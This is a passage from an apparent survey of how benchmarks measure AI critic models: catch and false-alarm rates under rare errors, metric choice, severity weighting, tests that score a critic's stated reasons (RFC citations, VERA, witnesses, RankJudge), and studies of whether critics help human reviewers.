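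A clean copy can also reveal that a critic is flagging faulty work without detecting the faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-service agent. One critic saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it had seen the same text as for the clean runs, so it couldn't have detected the faults and was flagging that share of all runs, faulty or clean. When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

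Planted errors can look realistic, too. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. This answers the complaint that individual bugs look artificial, but a test can still contain the wrong mix of errors, such as convincing arithmetic slips and no omissions.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting the results by how often each type of error occurs in a random sample of real papers. Suppose a critic catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 40% of omissions. If the test has equal numbers of each, its overall catch rate is 65%. If four-fifths of the errors in real papers are omissions and the rest are arithmetic slips, the weighted rate is 50%. But the weights would have to come from errors that people have found, so types that reviewers usually overlook would still count for too little.

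## False alarms and rare errors

A critic's usefulness depends on the share of answers it checks that are flawed, as well as on the mix of error types. Many critique benchmarks contain about as many flawed answers as sound ones, which measures both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate efficiently. People who use critics rarely have such an even split. A company that checks routine work might have one flawed answer in fifty, while a mathematician checking AI-written attempts at an open problem might have one sound proof in twenty.

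### When errors are rare

A critic might catch 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. On a test with 500 flawed and 500 sound answers, it would flag 450 of the flawed ones and 50 of the sound ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, it would flag 18 of those and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, would be right.

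If $p$ is the share of answers that are sound, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{(1-p)\,c + p f}$$

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than relying on the base rates alone. The critic fails that standard because its verdicts are right on 90% of the 1,000 answers, while approving every answer would be right on 98%. It could still be worth using, since someone who reads only the 116 answers it flags will find 18 of the 20 flawed ones.

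Invented references in scientific papers are a real case of rare errors. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested 13 tools on 1,119 references, more than half of them faulty, and then calculated how the tools would do if only 2% were. (The 2% is an estimate, because audits usually count affected papers and not individual references.)

| Tool | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on the test | Flags that are right at 2% |
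|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 62.7 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 89.0 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 89.3 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 76.6 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 72.7 | 2.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 10 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on F1, which combines precision and recall. But when 2% of references are faulty, a reviewer would check about 38 of DeepSeek's flags to find one faulty reference, compared with about six of Gemini's. Gemini, however, misses more than half of the faulty references. Kim and colleagues recommend a tool with a higher catch rate when a missed error would be very harmful or when reviewers have time to check the extra flags.

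The mix doesn't affect which critic's flags are most reliable. The ratio of right flags to wrong ones is $\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{c}{f}$, and only the first factor depends on the mix. A balanced test can therefore rank critics' flags correctly by reliability but greatly overstate how reliable they will be in use.

### When sound answers are rare

When most answers are flawed, people usually read the ones that the critic approves. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, where AI systems produce many candidate solutions to hard problems and experts have time to read only some. The paper treats a valid solution as the "positive" class, so its "true negative rate" is the catch rate and its "false negative rate" is the false-alarm rate.

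Of all the candidates, the critic approves a share $p(1-f)$ that are valid and a share $(1-p)(1-c)$ that are flawed. Experts have to read both groups, so the number of candidates they read for each valid solution kept is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 candidates are valid, so $p = 0.05$. A critic with $c = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$ keeps 95 of the valid ones and lets through 380 flawed ones. The experts then read 475 candidates, or 5 for each valid solution, compared with 20 without a critic.

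In this setting, false alarms add very little reading time. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the experts would read 5.2 candidates per valid solution instead of 5, but they would lose five more valid solutions, any of which might be an important discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the false-alarm rate first, then look for the highest catch rate within it.

### Proposing errors and checking them separately

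Their system, OSVERIFY, applies the idea behind critics to the critic itself, since confirming a particular mistake should be easier than finding one. A language model first proposes errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full text available. A second prompt has the model classify each proposed error as unreal, minor or substantial (serious enough to invalidate the solution). The model does this 16 times per error, and the system rejects the solution if any one error gets enough "substantial" votes.

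Nie and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare judgements of whole solutions with judgements of specific proposed errors. AUROC is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On research-level mathematics, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific proposed errors.

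However, the 0.68 is for 94 solutions that people had labelled, while the 0.90 is for proposed errors that another model had labelled. Some of the proposed errors may also be plain misreadings that are easy to dismiss.

The results for whole solutions are better evidence. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The voting method takes 16 separate verdicts on the whole solution.

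| Benchmark | Valid / invalid solutions | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 / 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 / 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVERIFY let through 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did. When Nie and colleagues trained the model to check proposed errors, the reduction rose to 57%.

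With so few valid solutions, a 5% limit allows only one or two false alarms per benchmark, and Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the test items. But they also ran a fairer test on the Putnam problems, using 100 other valid solutions to set the threshold. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. OSVERIFY's advantage over voting therefore seems real, although 2 false alarms in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

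Valid solutions weren't rare in these benchmarks, so the saving in practice has to be calculated. On FirstProof-Eval, 37% of the solutions were valid. At that share and a 5% false-alarm rate, replacing voting with OSVERIFY would reduce the number of candidates read per valid solution from 2.1 to 1.7. If only 5% were valid, the number would fall from 13.8 to 9.4.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY with stronger models on real research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes. It also found errors in papers already published in leading journals, and their authors made revisions in response. This shows that the method can find errors that specialists have missed. But Nie and colleagues don't say how many false complaints came with the real ones, so readers can't tell how much expert time each discovery took.

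### Why common scores can favour the wrong critic

We can compare three critics on the earlier set of 2,000 candidates, of which 100 are valid. We compute F1 with flawed answers as the class to detect, as in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | Valid solutions kept | Candidates read per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | 80.8% | 88.8 | 95 | 5.0 |
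| Catches 95%, false-alarm rate 50% | 92.8% | 96.1 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Rejects everything | 95.0% | 97.4 | 0 | – |

Accuracy and F1 both rank the critics in the wrong order for someone who wants to keep the valid solutions. They put the critic that rejects everything first, although it would leave the experts with nothing to read. Reading time alone isn't enough either, because it favours the second critic, which rejects half of the valid solutions.

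AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed solutions, but it averages over all thresholds, and a user needs only one. A hypothetical critic that gives 60% of flawed solutions the highest suspicion score and scores everything else at random has an AUROC of 0.80. A second critic gives every flawed solution a fairly high score, but 30% of sound solutions get scores in the same range, in no particular order. Its AUROC is 0.85. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, the first critic catches 62% of flawed solutions and the second only 17%. If 5% of candidates are sound and experts read only those the critic doesn't flag, they would read 8.6 candidates per sound solution with the first critic and 17.7 with the second.

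Balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and sound answers equal weight, has a similar limitation. The critic with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 90%, as does a critic that catches 80% of flawed answers and never raises a false alarm. But if 2% of answers are flawed, about 16% of the first critic's flags are right, compared with all of the second's.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for this measure for comparing how often different models misbehave. If one model breaks a rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge will on average measure a gap of $10 \times (c - f)$ points. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy also has the largest $c - f$, so the gap it measures is on average closest to the real one.

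In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A flags 196 responses and catches 63 of the violations, while judge B flags 116 and catches 47. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but B has the higher accuracy and F1. A team that reads every flag would have to read 80 more with A to find 16 more violations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the violations are.

### True complaints that waste time

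So far every true flag has counted as a success, but even a trivial one takes time to read. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment about style can be worse than no comment, for example when it flags a typo in a personal research notebook.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and reviewed its 316 complaints about 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263 (83%) as real mistakes, but considered only 86 (27% of all complaints) substantive enough to affect the results or confuse a typical reader. The 27% is probably higher than usual, because they chose papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake.

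Under the earlier assumptions (a real catch saves 60 minutes, each check takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20), the 316 complaints would save an average of about 37 minutes each if catching any real mistake saved the full 60. If catching minor mistakes saved no time, the average would be only 3 minutes.

The same checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers. A verdict of "contains an error" would probably be right for most of them, but without the error's severity, it would hardly help anyone decide which papers to read.

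Some benchmarks give credit for minor comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 changes, each with a known defect. It counted a comment as useful if the comment identified the defect or made any other constructive suggestion, even about style. By this measure, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

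Other comments are neither false nor useful. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 269 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing a human reviewer had written. About 43% were meaningful and 25% were not. The remaining 32% were generic comments, such as requests to double-check a change. A developer still has to read a generic comment to find out that there is nothing to act on.

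One remedy is to weight findings by severity. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives critical findings in code review a weight of 4, high-severity ones 2, medium ones 1 and low ones 0.5. This is better than treating them all alike, but eight low-severity findings still score as much as one critical finding. A score that reflected reviewers' time would subtract something for each comment they had to read.

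Reporting catch rates separately by severity avoids the need to agree on how much each level should count. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, the best reviewers found about a third of the defects overall. But GPT-5.2, when it revised its own reviews, found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones. The overall figure understates GPT-5.2's value to a team that mainly wants to avoid serious failures.

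### What readers need to recalculate a score

Anyone can redo these calculations for their own error rate if a benchmark reports catch and false-alarm rates separately, but several recent benchmarks don't. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* gives only catch rates, and Pereira and colleagues' benchmark can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate on sound code because every item contains a defect.

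The false-positive rate also depends on how it is defined. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports a rate of 2.8% for its own system on astrophysics papers without planted errors, counting the share of complaints that were clearly false. The system made 106 complaints about 15 papers, so an author would receive about seven on a paper that the benchmark treats as clean, though some may identify real, existing errors.

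A critic's false-positive rate, the share of its complaints that are false, can rise even when it makes fewer false complaints. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69. To show the workload of checking complaints, a benchmark should report the number of complaints per sound answer and how many were false, trivial or serious.

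If a critic outputs a suspicion score, the benchmark should report its catch rate at several false-alarm limits, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, with thresholds chosen on separate items. The benchmark also needs many sound answers to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flawed answers and raises one false alarm on 100 sound ones. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between almost zero and 5.4%. If 2% of answers are flawed, the share of flagged answers that are actually flawed could then be between 25% and 99%.

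Even a precisely measured false-alarm rate may not hold for new material or at a later date. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% on the original references to 76% on references to newer papers, many of which probably weren't in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the original references rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, apparently because the online service had changed.

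A team can easily check its critic's false-alarm rate when nearly all the team's answers are sound. In the example with 2% flawed answers, the critic flagged 11.6% of all answers, close to its false-alarm rate of 10%. Measuring the catch rate is much harder, because the team would first have to find enough flawed answers.

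## Tests that score the reason a critic gives

Benchmarks that measure catch and false-alarm rates, however precisely, usually count any flag on a flawed answer as a success, even if the critic objected to the wrong thing. *RealCritic* scores the critic's corrected solution rather than only its verdict, but a critic can write that solution without using its own critique. Four projects from 2026 score the reason itself, which requires a way to tell right reasons from wrong ones.

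### The same citation at two dates

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests critics on one kind of error: citing a document that a newer one has replaced. It uses 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the test needs no annotators.

One of the 48 is RFC 2821, a standard for sending email, which RFC 5321 replaced in 2008. Every question asks which document specifies something as of a certain date, and each replacement comes with four answers to judge:

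- The fault cites RFC 2821 for a date after the replacement, which is wrong.
- The date control cites RFC 2821 for a date before the replacement, which is right.
- The current-document control cites RFC 5321 for the later date, which is also right.
- The decoy comes from another pair, in which a newer document amended an older one without replacing it. The answer cites the older document, which is still in force.

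A critic that objects to every old citation will catch the fault but fail the date control. A critic that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will fail the decoy.

The critic sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence that mentions the replacement. For each objection, it names a document and picks one of six reasons, such as "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error". It gets credit for catching the fault only if it names the cited document and gives "replaced" as the reason.

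In a pilot study, the date controls showed that one critic's high catch rate was misleading. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the strongest critics, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were right for their date.

Scoring the reason made the most difference on sound answers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22, but neither ever called that document out of date. Counting every objection would have overstated how often they made that mistake. A reader would still have wasted time on the other objections, so a benchmark should report both the total number of objections and the number that make the specific mistake being tested.

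### When the critic gets an incomplete record

In practice, a critic may also receive a record of which documents are still in force. With a correct record, all four critics caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so we learn little about the critics from this result.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, which made 24 outdated documents appear to be in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each critic caught.

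| Critic | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record marked unverified | Warning that record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 faults from the texts alone and 1 with the incomplete record. It passed the other 23 answers without objection. When the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, the number of faults it caught fell from 22 to 4.

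A warning restored most of the lost catches for three critics, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys when given the record without the warning, and 8 when given both, the same number as with no record. The record was right about every decoy, so the critics seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other.

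The drop from 23 to 1 shows that a test that always supplies a correct reference can hide how much a critic depends on that reference. The drop isn't evidence that Gemini can't compare documents, because it's reasonable to trust a record that shows no sign of being incomplete.

The test has its own validity problem, since a critic can pick "replaced" just because two documents look alike. Among pairs with near-identical titles, the median similarity between the old and new abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys. Critics mistook decoys for replacements only when the titles were nearly the same, and Gemma caught only 2 of the 15 replacements whose titles had changed. But because every explicit mention of the replacement had been removed, resemblance was much of the evidence the critics had. The test would need full documents to distinguish a careful inference from a guess based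 on similar wording.

### Reasoning that a program can check

Hu and colleagues, whose human audit found so many unreliable explanations behind vulnerability verdicts, ask the critic for more than a reason from a list. It has to fill in a structured record with four parts:

- the variables and memory operations involved
- each operation in order, with the path through the code and the resulting change of state
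- whether each type of bug occurs
- the verdict

The possible states of a block of memory are unallocated, allocated and freed.

In the earlier cache example, a model wrongly treated removing an entry from an index as freeing the entry's memory. The structured record expresses this error as a specific claim that the memory went from "allocated" to "freed" at that line. The checking program, VERA, finds nothing in the supplied code to support the claim. It also detects that the record omits the operations that actually free the memory.

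VERA looks for eight kinds of fault. It mostly uses fixed rules, which check, for example, that the variables exist and that the verdict agrees with the listed bugs. It uses a language model for faults that need more interpretation, such as unsupported assumptions.

To test VERA, Hu and colleagues planted faults in records using 13 kinds of mutation, such as deleting a step or flipping the verdict. VERA caught every planted fault of three kinds: references to undeclared paths, wrong state changes and contradictory verdicts. It caught only 53% to 71% of faults that made the list of variables and operations wrong or the steps incomplete. For unsupported assumptions, the result depended on the language model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 caught 20% to 55%, and Mistral Large caught at least 90%.

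In cases where VERA's mostly rule-based checks found a fault, a language model judging a free-text explanation reported no error 86.8% of the time. The paper's headline claim, that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that language-model judges miss, is based on this result. But the figure is a share of VERA's own findings and doesn't account for errors that VERA missed.

The 87% figure is doubtful even as a share of VERA's findings. The free-text explanation and the structured record were separate outputs, so a fault in the record may not have appeared in the explanation. The paper's table of agreement between VERA and the judges also implies a lower figure, at most 59%, 66% or 78% depending on the judge. The judges' results also depended heavily on their instructions. When they had to check for the eight kinds of fault one by one, they flagged faults in most explanations, including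 many faults that VERA didn't find.

The mutation tests favour VERA somewhat, because the planted faults follow the same eight categories as its checks. The critic could choose a verdict from the general look of the code and then write a consistent record to justify it. A sparse record also gives VERA less to check. Five of the six models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano failed to produce one in a quarter of its attempts.

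### Critiques that carry their own evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* replaces the answer key with evidence, such as a counterexample, that someone can check from a short excerpt of the answer. The paper's term for this evidence is a "witness." In the pen problem, the faulty addition in step 3 would be a witness.

A critique consists of a claim and a witness $w$. A verifier $V$ with a limited budget $B$ checks the witness against the question $q$ and the answer $a$:

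$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}$$

The critique is valid if the verifier upholds it. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic in a given group produces a valid critique showing that it is wrong or too obscure to verify. This is weaker than being correct, because a better critic might still refute the answer.

In the experiment, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question and an answer to it in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models could get a question thrown out by refuting the author's answer or showing that the question was ill-posed. They also answered the question themselves, and its author either accepted each answer or alleged an error. The two models then debated the allegation, and the remaining models voted on it. Unanimous votes stood, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer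 science decided the rest.

The authors disputed 618 of 1,819 answers. The models upheld 566 of the allegations, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. (These add up to 620, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

The rules required the judges to reject a critique that called a proof circular when its real fault was a missing case, even though verdict matching would have given that critique full marks. But a critique that identified one real error and also made a false claim still won outright.

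In one example, an answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces gave the formula for one measure of size under the name of another. The critic quoted the mistake and gave the right formula, so a judge could check the point without reading the rest of the answer. The defender admitted the error. Five of the six judges upheld the critique, but the sixth, GPT-3.5, sided with the defender because of that admission.

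The experiment was less strict than the definition suggests. The critic's output format had a verdict and free-text notes but no separate place for a witness. The judges were also told to treat a concession by the defender as proof that the critic was right, so a confident critic could win with a false objection if the defender conceded too easily.

The scoring can't separate skill at critique from skill at writing hard questions. The probability that model $b$'s answer survives on question $i$ by model $a$ is

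$$\Pr(\text{survives}) = \sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})$$

where $\beta_b$ is the answering strength of $b$, $\delta_{a,i}$ adjusts for the particular question, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The remaining term, $\alpha_a$, combines the author's ability to write difficult questions with its ability to find errors. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. The resulting answering scores correlated well with three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85), but this doesn't validate the test as a measure of critique.

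The paper also used GPT-5.4 to check the critiques. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of those by GPT-3.5, which had answered only 16% of questions correctly. The paper concludes that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But its F1 scores are almost exactly what the F1 formula gives if GPT-5.4 checked only critiques that alleged an error. If so, the agreement rates show how often the complaints were right, and a critic could score 95% while missing most errors.

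GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged 4.2% of the pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was 14.5% to 18.3% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5. Two answers with the same mistake would look compatible, so this method can't count every missed error.

Human checking was also slow. People spent about 90 hours on 186 claims (including some from preliminary work), or roughly half an hour per claim.

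### Scoring the verdict, place and type together

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, give the critic two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same source document. One conversation contains a planted flaw in a single turn. There are seven types of flaw, such as contradicting an earlier turn, inventing an answer or refusing a question that the source answers. The critic must name the better conversation $y$, the flawed turn $r$ and the type of flaw $t$, and it earns a point only if all three match the label:

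$$c = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y^* \land \hat{r} = r^* \land \hat{t} = t^*]$$

With four turns and seven types, a blind guess would be right once in 56 attempts, compared with once in two for the verdict alone.

A language model, GPT-5.5, generates the two conversations separately, because if they differed by only one sentence, a critic could find the flaw just by comparing them. Both conversations contain the same trap. If the flaw is an invented answer, for instance, the user in each conversation asks something that the source can't answer, and the better assistant admits that it doesn't know.

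GPT-5.5 also checked that each pair had the intended flaw in the right turn and no other unsupported claims, which reduced the set from 1,200 pairs to 821. Tang, Liu and colleagues dropped another 118 because all the critics had given the same verdict on them, which left 703. They then inspected a random 120 and found 17 with noisy or ambiguous labels. After removing these and the hardest 5% of the rest, they had 652 pairs.

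They dropped the hardest pairs because bad labels were concentrated among them. In a separate experiment, a small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as high as one trained on the easiest three-fifths. This result supports the cut, though the cut probably also removed some valid hard cases.

Some bad labels almost certainly remain. If the 583 uninspected pairs had the same error rate as the sample, about 83 of them were noisy or ambiguous. The final cut removed only 34 pairs, so roughly 50 or more of the remaining 652 would still be bad.

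The filtering also changed the mix of flaws. Only 30 of 174 pairs with a disorganised answer passed the filter, compared with 140 of 171 with an unnecessary refusal. Disorganisation is a matter of degree, and the checker often rated the supposedly disorganised answer as clear enough. The final score therefore gives little weight to a flaw that people may also find hard to judge.

The ranking of the 21 critics hardly changed when the researchers stopped requiring critics to name the type of flaw correctly (the rank correlation was 0.968). Both versions still required critics to identify the right turn, so this comparison doesn't show how much locating the flaw adds to the verdict. The weakest critics overused the label "evasion" by up to 42 percentage points.

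Two critics ranked higher on conversations they had generated themselves. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator for a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd as a critic and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 critics kept almost the same order. A developer comparing critics should therefore leave out the model that generated the conversations, or at least test it on another model's conversations.

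### What the four tests credit and what they cost

| Test | What earns credit | What a critic could still fake | Cost | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls (Shah and colleagues) | Naming the cited document as replaced | An inference based only on similar wording | About 1,200 model calls per critic | Collections with a reliable list of replacements |
| Structured records (Hu and colleagues) | Fields that agree with the code and each other | A consistent record written to fit a guess | New rules for each class of bug | Errors that a program can track as changes of state |
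| Witnesses (*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*) | A specific flaw that the judges confirm | A false objection that the defender concedes | About $3,300 and 90 hours of expert time for eight models | Subjects in which a short excerpt can prove an answer wrong |
| Joint labels (Tang, Liu and colleagues) | The right conversation, turn and type of flaw | An understanding of why the turn is flawed | From about $1.50 per critic, once the pairs exist | Conversations about a source document |

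### Do fixed lists penalise good critiques?

One objection to these tests is that a good critique may not fit the reasons or fields they provide. How serious this is depends on how many kinds of flaw the test contains.

In Shah and colleagues' test, critics that had both texts and no record rarely objected for the wrong reason. The four critics objected to 158 faults in total and gave the expected reason for 157. Every fault was an outdated citation, so there was little else to object to.

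The list of reasons did affect the results when the record was incomplete. The researchers later added a reason for cases where the record conflicted with the evidence, and Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 affected faults. Gemini could apparently recognise a conflict in many cases that had looked like silent approval. The other three critics used the new reason on only 0 to 3 faults, so the lack of a suitable option doesn't explain most of their silence.

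A list of reasons can give a critic hints as well as restrict its answers. Claude never used the new reason, but its ordinary catches rose from 9 to 13 when that reason was available. This may be chance, or the new reason may have reminded Claude that records can be wrong.

Hu and colleagues have some evidence that their eight categories are broad enough. They had three language models describe errors in 3,000 structured records in their own words. The models produced 324 different labels, and the researchers could fit 313 of them into the categories. But the models were reading records already in the fixed format, so the exercise couldn't reveal good arguments that the format had left out.

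A security expert, for example, might correctly dismiss a warning because they know the project always calls a function in a certain way. Under VERA's rules, this reason counts as an unsupported assumption unless the supplied code shows it. The rule is useful against invented claims, but it also penalises experts for using what they know about the project.

In Tang, Liu and colleagues' test, 11 of the 17 pairs that the human check removed were supposed to show an assistant failing to ask for clarification. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification is often debatable, and a critic could reasonably call the same answer evasive. The type of flaw barely affects the ranking, so the benchmark could score it separately and still give critics credit for finding the right turn.

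Using witnesses removes the need for a fixed list of reasons, but it favours flaws that someone can prove from a short excerpt. A missing step may qualify, because the critic can point to the gap. Misleading emphasis across a whole report is much harder to prove this way, even if every reader agrees it is there.

A benchmark could still score expected reasons automatically and have a person read the others. In Shah and colleagues' test without a record, that person would have had to check an unexpected reason on only one of the 192 faults. But the critics also raised objections unrelated to dates on 69 of the 192 answers that cited the current document, so the person would mostly have been reading objections to correct answers.

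## Whether benchmark scores predict how much a critic helps people

A critic can give the right reason for rejecting an answer and still not help the reader, who may have already spotted the flaw or may not believe the explanation. A benchmark therefore has predictive validity only if critics that score higher on it help people judge answers more accurately.

### The study that would settle it

A direct test needs several critics with known benchmark scores and a group of people who judge one pool of answers, sometimes unaided and sometimes with one of the critics. Nobody should judge the same answer twice, because they would remember it. The experimenters therefore rotate the answers until different people have judged each one under every condition. The uplift from critic $k$ is

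$$U_k = A_{\text{with critic } k} - A_{\text{unaided}}$$

where $A$ is the share of answers that people judge correctly. Predictive validity is then the correlation between $U_k$ and the benchmark score across the critics.

If the critics ranged from tiny models to the best available, benchmark scores would almost certainly correlate with how much the critics help people, through model size alone. A more useful test would include critics that have similar verdict accuracy but give different reasons for their verdicts, such as o3 and o3-mini in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

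Adding two conditions would help interpret the result, one in which people see only the critic's verdict and another in which they see the critique without the verdict. If the verdict alone helped people as much as the full critique, the explanation would be adding nothing, and verdict accuracy would be sensible to measure.

Such a study would take a lot of human labour. When accuracy is near 70%, it takes 1,000 judgements to estimate people's accuracy with one critic to within about 3 percentage points either way. Testing ten critics and an unaided condition would therefore take 11,000 judgements, or about 1,800 hours at ten minutes each. It would take more than 9,000 hours if each judgement took fifty minutes, the time CriticGPT's contractors typically spent on a review. Ten critics would still give only a rough estimate of how closely benchmark scores track uplift. If the two correlated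 at 0.7 in the study, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92.

None of the experiments below fully follows this design. Most tested one critic or assistant, which can show whether it helped but not whether critics with better scores help more.

### Critics in 2022 and 2024

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment on summaries, people found about 50% more flaws with a critic's help. Six people looked for flaws in each set of summaries, either unaided or with up to eight criticisms from the model. The model's criticisms could have led people to report spurious flaws, so some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged about the same share of the reported flaws to be valid in both conditions (71% and 73%).

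The critic therefore helped people find real flaws, although the true gain on planted flaws could plausibly be between 4 and 32 points. It is less clear whether people judged the summaries more accurately overall, because the correct ratings were unknown. With the critic, their average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Saunders and colleagues found that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them depended on the task. They generated two answers to a question and chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw or its critiques, which people checked and ranked by severity. Using the estimates led to better choices for summaries and logic puzzles, while using the critiques led to better choices for addition and reading comprehension.

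One possible reason for the result on summaries is that a model recognises the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes. It could then correctly predict that a summary has a flaw without being able to identify it.

McAleese and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. They trained a classifier to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, then looked at the 10% of cases where it was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54% of them. The classifier and the critics were trained differently, so this doesn't directly compare one model's verdicts with its explanations. But it does show that a model can produce useful critiques even when a related model's verdict is wrong.

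McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors a draft critique from CriticGPT to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. On natural bugs, raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4% of comparisons. CriticGPT's unedited critiques did about as well, so editing did not clearly improve them overall.

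A second experiment tested whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to identify which of two solutions to a competition programming problem passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to get suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution. A critic from the same project thus looked strong at catching inserted bugs but gave people little or no help on harder code.

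Neither experiment tested whether training on the contractors' judgements produced a better model, which was the benefit OpenAI ultimately wanted. McAleese and colleagues considered that test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

### One assistant in nine forms

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closest to separating an assistant's accuracy from its usefulness. For the paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a fact-checker for sentences written by Gemini. It searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

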